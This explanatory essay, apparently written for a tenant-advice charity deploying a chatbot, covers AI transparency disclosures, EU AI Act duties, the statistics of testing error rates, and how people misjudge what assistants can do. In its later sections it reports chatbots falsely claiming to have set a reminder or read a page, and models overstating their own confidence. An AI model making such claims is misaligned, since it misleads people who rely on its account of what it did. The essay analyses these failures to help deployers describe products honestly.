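Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, tested its GPT-4V assistant with users before launching it. It began with nearly 200 testers in March 2023 and had 16,000 by September, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions of photographs a day. One tester reported that the assistant had confidently listed a menu item that didn't exist. Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the road, and it offers to connect them to a human volunteer. These warnings are plain because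 they name particular things users might otherwise do, and Be My Eyes could write them without knowing everything GPT-4V could do.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their leading models. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what effects that use has.

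Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that sometimes found things they had missed. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or provide more information, which raised the average by almost ten points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company puts into dealing with the researchers, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

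The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made several stricter, so the drop doesn't mean that companies published 30% less. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues decided that it wasn't useful to say a language model is capable of "text generation", so they now ask for a list of the abilities that the company specifically trained for. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points each.

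Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used, but in 2025 it didn't. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results when they released their models, and seven listed the abilities they had trained for. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. The charity can get a score from almost any provider, but it usually can't check the score or tell how much of it comes from memorised answers.

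Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation. Good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks can help someone sue the company. Only four of the 13 companies published risk evaluations at release. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also run consumer apps, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions. The charity might therefore have some reason to prefer such a supplier, although Amazon, which is in this group, scored only 39.

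Wan and colleagues republished the study in a journal in 2026, but there doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition of the index. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 results as current.

### What the EU AI Act makes providers pass on

The Act calls any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". The charity is one, but it is probably also a provider in the Act's wider sense because it offers the chatbot under its own name. The definition of a provider, quoted in JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, applies "whether for payment or free of charge". A provider that builds its system around an AI model is also a "downstream provider", under a definition that the Bundesnetzagentur reproduces. If the charity bought a finished chatbot with the supplier's name on it, the supplier would be the downstream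 provider and the charity only a deployer.

(An English charity that serves only tenants in England is probably outside the Act altogether. But a provider that sells the same model in the EU has to prepare the documents anyway, so the charity can ask for them.)

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information, which includes the tasks the provider intends the model for, its acceptable use policy, release date, size and licence, the formats it accepts, and information about its training data.

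The list doesn't include test results or error rates, which belong in a separate file that the provider must show to the authorities if they ask. So a provider could supply everything on the list and still leave the charity unable to say how often the model is wrong. The charity could argue that the list is only a minimum and that nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing something about its errors. That seems the better reading, but the Act also lets providers protect trade secrets, and a provider would no doubt cite this protection. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation at all unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks.

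The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to answering further questions from downstream providers, normally within 14 days, if the answers are necessary for understanding the model, but it only encourages them to consider publishing the information. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of their 13 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI had signed part of it, and five companies, including Meta, hadn't signed.

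These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shortly before enforcement began, it opened a way for downstream providers to complain about model providers, described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's general form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes complaints about these duties, so a tenant who suspects that a provider has hidden a weakness from the charity would have to persuade the charity to complain.

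### Providers' reasons for secrecy

Providers often appeal to trade secrets. Wan and colleagues think that companies withhold details of computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage, and of training data partly because copyright holders are suing them. But IBM scored 95, with full marks on training data and computing, and Writer scored 72. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because IBM said its model cost about $10 million, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions has more to lose from disclosure.

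The charity's simpler reply is that it isn't asking how to build the model. A rival would learn little from a list of the subjects on which the model tends to be wrong, since the rival could rent the model and find out.

Detailed descriptions of a company's defences help attackers, which is the security argument for withholding them. But eight of the 13 companies told the index what they do to prevent theft of their models, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Testers also keep some material private. In the o3 card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, withholds detailed results from one set of tests because the tests are still private. If a test became public, its questions could end up in training data and make its results unreliable. A provider can publish a score and keep the questions secret, but then outsiders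 can't repeat the test.

The risk of misuse is a stronger argument for withholding details when few people have noticed an ability and nobody can yet block it. It supports keeping the details off a public web page, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them from a deployer who is about to offer that ability to the public. A provider with thousands of customers can't tell them all a secret, but it could still restrict the ability by default and tell them in general terms what it has restricted. A notice saying "We have restricted location-finding from images, and the restriction is imperfect" would be enough to make the charity reconsider photo uploads.

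### Updates that make a description untrue

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat had been testing how well different models could work out where photographs were taken. In an account carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Bellingcat reported that the new GPT-5 Pro and Thinking models were less accurate than some older ones, and that one beach was wrongly placed in France. OpenAI had also removed the option of choosing older models. It brought GPT-4o back after complaints, but the OpenAI models that had done best in Bellingcat's tests remained unavailable. A guide for journalists that correctly recommended ChatGPT for this task in July would have been out of date a month later.

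An update can also make a model better in one way and worse in another. On a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly and o1 answered 47%, but o3 also invented answers to 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall. If the charity moved from o1 to o3 and counted only correct answers, it would miss the increase in invented ones.

A provider can update a model without telling the deployer. If the charity's software requests a model by its general name, the provider may start sending the questions to a newer version under the same name. It may also change its filters, or store the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run, which can alter the answers. All 13 companies in the index published a change log, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, had no published protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues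 point out that without one, a customer may struggle to tell whether it is using the right version.

Even system cards change after publication. OpenAI corrected some results in the o3 card in July 2025, added a section in April 2026, and has since marked the system as no longer in production. The web version now gives its publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the models came out. The charity should keep its own dated copy of any card it relies on.

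Many providers let customers choose a fixed version, which stays the same until the provider retires it. This is the simplest way to keep a description true, because last month's test results still apply, but the charity misses improvements and corrections. The charity can still make its description untrue by editing its advice pages or the system prompt.

When the provider announces a new version, the charity can test it on its old questions before switching. The test should include questions the assistant used to decline, since an update can add abilities as well as remove them. Suppose the old version declined all 200 questions about Scottish tenancies and the new one answers 30 of them. The promise on the charity's page that the assistant deals only with England would then be untrue, even though nobody at the charity had changed the wording. The charity can stay on the old version until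 it has dealt with the Scottish answers.

If the provider gives no notice, the charity will find out about a new ability only by testing regularly. A short set of questions every week would be enough, including one that asks where a photograph of a street was taken. If the assistant starts naming the street, the charity should turn off photo uploads before it edits the page.

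## What test results allow a deployer to say

Suppose the charity has connected a calendar, corrected its advice pages and moved to a newer model. Its advisers ask the assistant 600 questions and mark 12 answers wrong, an error rate of 2%. Because a tenant who trusts an invented legal deadline may miss the real one, they also look for invented deadlines and find none.

The charity shouldn't announce that the assistant gives 400 wrong answers a month. That figure applies the test's 2% error rate to the about 20,000 questions tenants send each month, and a different set of 600 test questions would probably have produced a different rate.

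### Twelve wrong answers in 600

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a score of 98% could describe. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Tenants will ask questions that aren't among the advisers' 600, so the charity needs the generalized figure, which is less certain because the test is only a sample.

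The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the test and n is the number of questions. For the charity's test, it is √(0.02 × 0.98/600), or about 0.57 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 2% error rate, from about 0.9% to 3.1%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula tends to make the interval too narrow in small tests. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which free software can calculate. For 12 errors in 600, the Wilson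 interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%, or roughly 230 to 690 wrong answers a month.

The "95%" means that if many charities ran tests like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. As Bowyer and colleagues note, people often take it to mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. That reading requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If the charity assumes that every rate was equally likely, it gets almost the same range, so the misreading does little harm here.

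A deployer can use this result to say "If our test questions were typical, about 1% to 3.5% of answers are wrong", but not "The assistant is at least 98% accurate", because the true accuracy could easily be 97%.

The overall test result also doesn't support a claim about each subject. If 60 of the questions were about eviction and the model got 6 of those wrong, out of 12 wrong answers in total, its error rate for eviction is 10%, with an interval of about 5% to 20%.

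The charity may also want to announce an improvement if the next version of the model gets only 8 of the same 600 questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing versions question by question, because both will tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose the new version corrects 10 old mistakes and makes 6 new ones. Sixteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so the charity has little evidence that the new version is better.

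### No invented deadlines in 600

If the assistant invents a deadline with probability p each time it answers, the chance that n answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The charity wants to know how large p could be before a clean test would be a surprise. If a surprise means something with a chance of 5%, the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 answers the limit is 0.5%, which allows up to 100 invented deadlines a month.

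Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications or had not yet had a disaster themselves. They advised using it for samples of more than 30.

The charity can say, "We found no invented deadlines in 600 answers, so a rate above 0.5% is unlikely," but not, "The assistant doesn't invent deadlines." It should also consider which questions could lead the assistant to invent one. If these are mainly the 60 eviction questions, the rate for a tenant facing eviction could plausibly be as high as 3/60, or one answer in 20.

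A deployer needs a very large test to support a claim that errors are very rare. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support this. It had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, but somebody would have had to check 300,000 of them. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement carried no financial penalty, according to The HIPAA Journal.

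### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

A test that finds no errors is good evidence that common errors are absent, but it can easily miss rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how rare an error must be before such a test is poor evidence against it. The paper is about red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to tests for invented deadlines.

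If the assistant invents a deadline in 1% of its answers, or 200 a month, the chance that 299 answers contain none is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. Kaur calls passing such a model "false certification". With the charity's 600 answers, that risk falls to about 0.2%. But if the rate is 0.1%, or 20 invented deadlines a month, the assistant has a 55% chance of completing all 600 answers without inventing one.

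The likelihood ratio measures how far a test result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses. It is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Kaur's example uses 520 clean trials to compare a harm rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.05%. A model with the higher rate has about a 59% chance of producing that result and a model with the lower rate has about a 77% chance, so the ratio is 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 44%.

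The same 520 clean trials distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate much better. The likelihood ratio is about 0.07, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Even one failure in 520 trials would favour the lower rate by about seven to one, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, and it is somewhat stronger evidence than a clean result.

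How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Kaur sets the required likelihood ratio at 1/(L × O), where O is the odds that the model is unsafe before the test and L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If the charity starts from even odds and thinks a bad launch ten times worse than a needless delay, it needs a ratio of 0.1 or less. These are the numbers of clean answers required:

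| Rate of invented deadlines | Number a month | To keep false certification below 5% | For a ratio of 0.1 against half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 29,956 | 46,049 |

If two advisers can mark 200 answers a week, they would need 23 weeks to mark the 4,602 answers in the middle row and more than four years to mark the 46,049 in the bottom row.

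The clean test of 600 supports "It is unlikely that one answer in a hundred contains an invented deadline," but not "Fewer than one answer in a thousand contains an invented deadline." It also doesn't show that the assistant can't invent one, since testing may fail to bring out an ability.

A more searching test can provide more evidence with less marking. An adviser could spend a session trying to make the assistant invent a deadline, perhaps by asking how many days a tenant has to object to a new boiler. Suppose a bad assistant would invent one in 90% of such sessions and a good assistant in 10%. One clean session then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and the charity would have to measure its own, starting with a version of the assistant known to invent deadlines. If the adviser adapts each question to the last answer, the whole session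 counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred questions. The charity also can't turn the result into a monthly figure, because ordinary tenants don't try to make the assistant invent deadlines.

### Questions that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that each question is an independent trial. But the advisers may have written 60 situations and worded each one ten ways. An assistant that gets a question about a lodger's deposit wrong in one wording will probably get it wrong in several, so those ten questions provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

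Miller measured this effect on published tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping. On mathematics problems that appeared in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. The charity would have the same problem if it translated its English questions into Polish and Amharic and counted every translation as a new question.

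A rough correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 600 questions count as about 316 independent ones. The upper limit from the rule of three then rises from 100 invented deadlines a month to about 190. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping where it matters.

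Testers can also confuse the share of questions that produce a wrong answer with the share of answers that are wrong. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card didn't give the number of harmful responses, so Kaur could not calculate how often a user would receive one. If the charity asks each question five times, it should report both how many of the 600 questions produced at least one wrong answer and how many of the 3,000 answers were wrong.

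Once the assistant is public, its mistakes will also come in groups. One outdated advice page can lead to wrong answers for everyone who asks about that subject until somebody notices, and a mistake early in a conversation can lead to mistakes in every later answer. The number of wrong answers may therefore vary from month to month by more than the interval suggests.

### Questions that tenants would not ask

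The calculations also assume that the test questions are like the ones tenants ask. Kaur shows that without an assumption like this, a clean test sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. If the advisers wrote all 600 questions in English and 1,000 of the month's questions arrive in other languages, all 1,000 answers could be wrong without contradicting the test results.

Tenants leave out dates, paste in whole letters from the landlord and ask three things at once. Because the chatbot is public, landlords, students and people trying to break it will use it too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises that tests of a customer-facing product should closely resemble real use in wording, style of interaction and difficulty. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test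 AI.

The charity can best match its test questions to the ones people really ask by drawing them at random from its log, with names removed. Before launch it has no log, so it might use emails to its advisers, although people probably write differently to an adviser than to an assistant. Even a random sample goes out of date. If the charity starts advertising help with eviction, it will get more eviction questions, and its overall error rate will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed.

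A large test doesn't solve this problem. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, on 4,326 questions. It found about 85% of them correct in late 2025 and about 91% in early 2026, after Google changed the model. With that many questions, the sampling error is only about one percentage point. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* concludes that the errors still amount to millions of wrong answers an hour.

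That conclusion depends on the questions being typical, and they weren't. They came from SimpleQA, a test for which OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Google objected that people don't search for such things and that the test's answer key contains errors. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a version that Google has corrected. That reasonably answers the objection about the key, but not the one about what people search for, because the corrected version keeps about a quarter of the original questions. The study supports "About 91% of the summaries answered SimpleQA questions correctly" but not "About 9% of Google's summaries are wrong."

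Readers can judge whether a test was representative only if they know what was in it. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the proposed order would require Workado, the company that sold the AI-text detector, to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The charity could similarly publish where its 600 questions came from, when the advisers asked them and who marked the answers.

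### Mistakes in the marking

An error rate is also only as good as the marking. Marking 600 answers is slow, so the charity may be tempted to have a second AI model do it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for the marker's own mistakes:

true share right = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p̂ is the share of answers the marker passes, q₁ is the share of right answers it passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it catches. Suppose a marker passes every right answer but catches only half the wrong ones. If it passes 98% of the assistant's answers, the true share of right answers is (0.98 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1 − 1), or 96%. The error rate is therefore 4%, and the charity should expect 800 wrong answers a month instead of the 400 it would estimate from the raw pass rate.

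A marker can also make a good assistant look worse than it is. In Lee and colleagues' example, the marker passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It therefore understates the accuracy of any model that is right more than 75% of the time and overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less often than that.

The correction works only if the charity knows how often the marker is wrong, which is hard to measure because a good assistant gives few wrong answers to test the marker on. If the advisers try the marker on 12 answers that they know to be wrong and it catches 6, the confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 25% to 75%. A score of 98% could then mean a true error rate from about 2.7% to 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the marker's error rates alongside the score and stating which sources of chance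 the confidence interval covers. For a test of this size, it would probably be better for people to mark every answer.

People also miss things. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a study found none. If the charity's advisers would notice only half the invented deadlines, a clean test of 600 limits the rate of noticeable ones to 0.5%, and the true rate could be 1%, or 200 a month.

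### Kinds of question that nobody has asked yet

Tenants will also ask about things that never occurred to the advisers. The charity can use its log to estimate how often this will happen. An adviser sorts 5,000 logged questions into kinds, such as "landlord kept the deposit for cleaning", and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are 150, the Good–Turing estimate is that 150/5,000, or 3%, of future questions will be of a kind that isn't in the log.

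This works because the next tenant's question is in nearly the same position as a question removed from the log at random. The removed question's kind will be missing from the other 4,999 only if it was one of the 150 questions whose kind occurs once, and the chance of that is 150 in 5,000.

Out of 20,000 questions a month, about 600 would then be of kinds that aren't in the log. A test drawn from the log can't include these kinds, so it can't measure how often the assistant gets them wrong. Even if the assistant gets exactly 2% of the other questions wrong, its overall error rate could be anything from 1.9%, if it gets all the new kinds right, to 4.9%, if it gets them all wrong.

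The estimate depends on how finely the adviser sorts the questions. If the adviser used a dozen broad subjects, none would occur just once and the estimate would be zero. Someone could get almost any figure by treating every difference of detail as a new kind of question. The method also assumes that future questions will be like past ones. A log from April 2026 would have been a poor guide to tenants' questions in May, when a new law changed the eviction rules.

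The 3% estimate describes what tenants ask, and the charity can't use it to estimate how many of the model's abilities remain undiscovered. Good–Turing needs a random sample of whatever it is estimating, and tenants' questions aren't a random sample of what a model can do. The assistant may answer a new kind of question well with abilities that the charity has already tested. It may also have abilities that no tenant ever asks it to use, and the log will never show these. For example, if no tenant has yet sent in a photograph of a street, the log can't show whether the model would recognise the street. The charity can therefore say "About 3% of coming questions will be of a kind we haven't seen", but not "We have seen 97% of what the assistant can do".

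## What readers infer from a short description

A description can be supported by the charity's test results and still leave tenants with false beliefs. The second premise of the sceptical argument is that readers take a plain description as an account of what the product can and cannot do. Researchers have tested parts of this premise, mostly by showing people a model's answers rather than a description of the model. A tenant who reads "Our assistant answers your questions about renting" is in a similar position, because they know one thing about the assistant and have to guess the rest.

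### Guessing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in people's guesses about whether a model will answer correctly the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

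These guesses can make a better model give worse results. Suppose two models both get all arithmetic right. The first can't do anything else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries them out might use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all three subjects. If the user asks each model ten questions on each subject they trust it with, the first gets 10 out of 10 right and the second gets 20 out of 30, although the second is at least as good on every question.

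To find out how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely the model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered another question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law to keeping track of footballers who swap positions. In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions left the estimate unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT to pick pairs that would probably change it. BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes people's estimates more often than a right one, 46% of the time against 32%.

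Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to predict what people would expect of eight models, and compared those predictions with how the models performed. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last and Alpaca, a far smaller model, came first. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. As a result, a stronger model can do worse on the uses people choose for it when mistakes are serious.

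The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca 0.392, out of a possible 1. With that weighting, a score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores therefore mean that people would have given each model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, with GPT-4's one or two percentage points higher than Alpaca's. The participants were also judging unnamed, hypothetical models, and nobody observed them choosing what to use a model for. A safer conclusion is that people are bad at predicting where any of these models will fail.

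There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of this test with current models, but other experiments have looked at the rules of thumb people use to predict how AI will perform. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever people struggle with. An early version of ChatGPT got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67% for the people they tested, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Yet participants asked to predict its results expected it to fail more often on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

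This habit can make people underestimate a product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a real chatbot for parenting questions. Some answers were closer to the question than others. If a parent had asked which car seat to buy, for example, a closer answer might explain where to fit the seat, while a more distant one might discuss baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who had seen closer answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen more distant ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so a parent who gave up on it after one silly mistake was probably missing useful advice.

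People also expect a product that is good at one task to be good at the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right a fixed share of the time on each task. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, their confidence changed about half as fast as the evidence warranted.

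Readers can reasonably infer some of a model's abilities from others, because a well-made product probably does several things well. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that users who can't tell where a model is reliable may find it hard to use well, even when it is very good on average.

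### Requests that assume too much

Tenants will also have beliefs about chatbots in general. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and handled only text. It couldn't open web pages, run programs or recall earlier conversations, so a user who asked it to do one of these things had apparently misunderstood what it could do.

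The researchers used AI models to pick out likely cases from 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, and then read the ones the models had picked. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they had 754, of which 450 contained at least one of eight mistaken assumptions. Four of the assumptions were common:

| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
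|---|---|---|
| Open a web page or use another online source | 221 | 25% |
| Work out sums like a calculator | 85 | 26% |
| Run a program | 84 | 36% |
| Produce a picture, a sound or a video | 62 | 63% |

The other four each appeared in eight conversations or fewer. They included the belief that the chatbot remembered an earlier conversation or could access the user's computer.

These counts don't show how common the mistakes are. The screening missed an unknown number of cases, and some users may have been testing the chatbot, or pasting in their homework without thinking about whether it could do all of it. Many chatbots have also gained some of the missing abilities since then. This makes it harder for the charity's tenants to guess what its assistant can do, because two products that look the same can have different tools. Someone whose usual chatbot opens links has good reason to expect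 the charity's assistant to open them too, but the charity has connected it only to its own advice pages.

### What a product tells people about itself

In most of these 450 conversations, the chatbot did not correct the user, and only 31% contained an explicit refusal. One user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2pm. Another asked it to consult a page of documentation, and it replied with "key points" about a different method from the one on the page.

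For a tenant, replies like these are part of the charity's public description of its product. They appear on the charity's website, often in answer to a question about what the assistant does, when the tenant is deciding whether to rely on it. A careful product page won't help a tenant who has just read in the chat that the assistant will remind them about their hearing. If American regulators judge a message by its net impression, promises in the chat very likely contribute to that impression.

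O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling users about a product's abilities outside the chat. They think pointing out which commonly expected features are missing may matter more than listing the ones that are there. The charity can also list the missing features in the system prompt, then test this by asking the assistant if it can open a link, email a landlord or remember today's conversation tomorrow.

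Models are not much better at judging how well they will do a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at particular tasks and found that every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't, though Claude models did improve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. If a tenant asks the assistant how sure it is about a deadline and it replies "95%", the charity has no grounds to vouch for that figure unless it has checked many similar estimates.

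A product can also give a false impression by behaving as if it knew more about the user than it does. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) observed eight blind or partially sighted people using a version of ChatGPT that answers spoken questions about what a phone's camera captures. It could read labels and compare chocolate bars, but it sometimes confirmed things that weren't true. It also asked participants to check things by eye, and never fully adapted when they explained that they couldn't see. It didn't keep describing a scene as they moved through it, so they had to ask repeatedly. Participants found the conversation fluent and human-like, which probably gave them little warning of these problems.

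Eight people are enough to reveal a kind of problem but not to show how often it happens. The charity should still expect a similar problem. For example, a tenant who writes "I find long letters hard to read" may assume the assistant will keep its answers short from then on, as a human adviser would.

### "Assistant", "companion" and "Autopilot"

The charity calls its product an "assistant", and some evidence from cars suggests that names matter. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that steer and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. It told them only the systems' names. According to Eric Teoh's *What's in a Name?* (2020), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, but at most 33% thought so for any of the other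 four, which included ProPilot Assist and Driving Assistant Plus. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

Tesla's Autopilot had been in the news for years, so its reputation, rather than its name, may explain some of the difference. Some drivers made the same mistake with the more modest names. Drivers who heard "assist" still had to guess how much help they would get, as will tenants who read "assistant".

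For language models, researchers have tested descriptions longer than a name. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 470 people. Each person was randomly assigned to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. A second study nine months later, with 604 people, found the same effect. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

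A single word on a product page probably has much less effect than a video of nearly five minutes. But the charity will make other choices about presentation, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that these can affect what people use a product for. Their participants assigned mathematics problems to either a person or an AI. People did better on an easy set (78% right, against 66% for the AI) and the AI did better on a hard set (66% against 23%), so the best plan was to split the work. Participants first made 60 practice decisions and saw the result of each. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants then gave it every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, but the result is some reason for the charity not to give its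 chatbot a name like Rosie.

### Whether use corrects the impression

Tenants could correct a false impression of the assistant by using it, but only if they noticed its mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people rated the right one higher only about 59% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

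People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure of. GPT-3.5, for example, got only 55% right. Someone used to a model doing better would look overconfident in this test. The difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones is more worrying for the charity, because a fluent explanation of the wrong deadline looks much like one of the right deadline.

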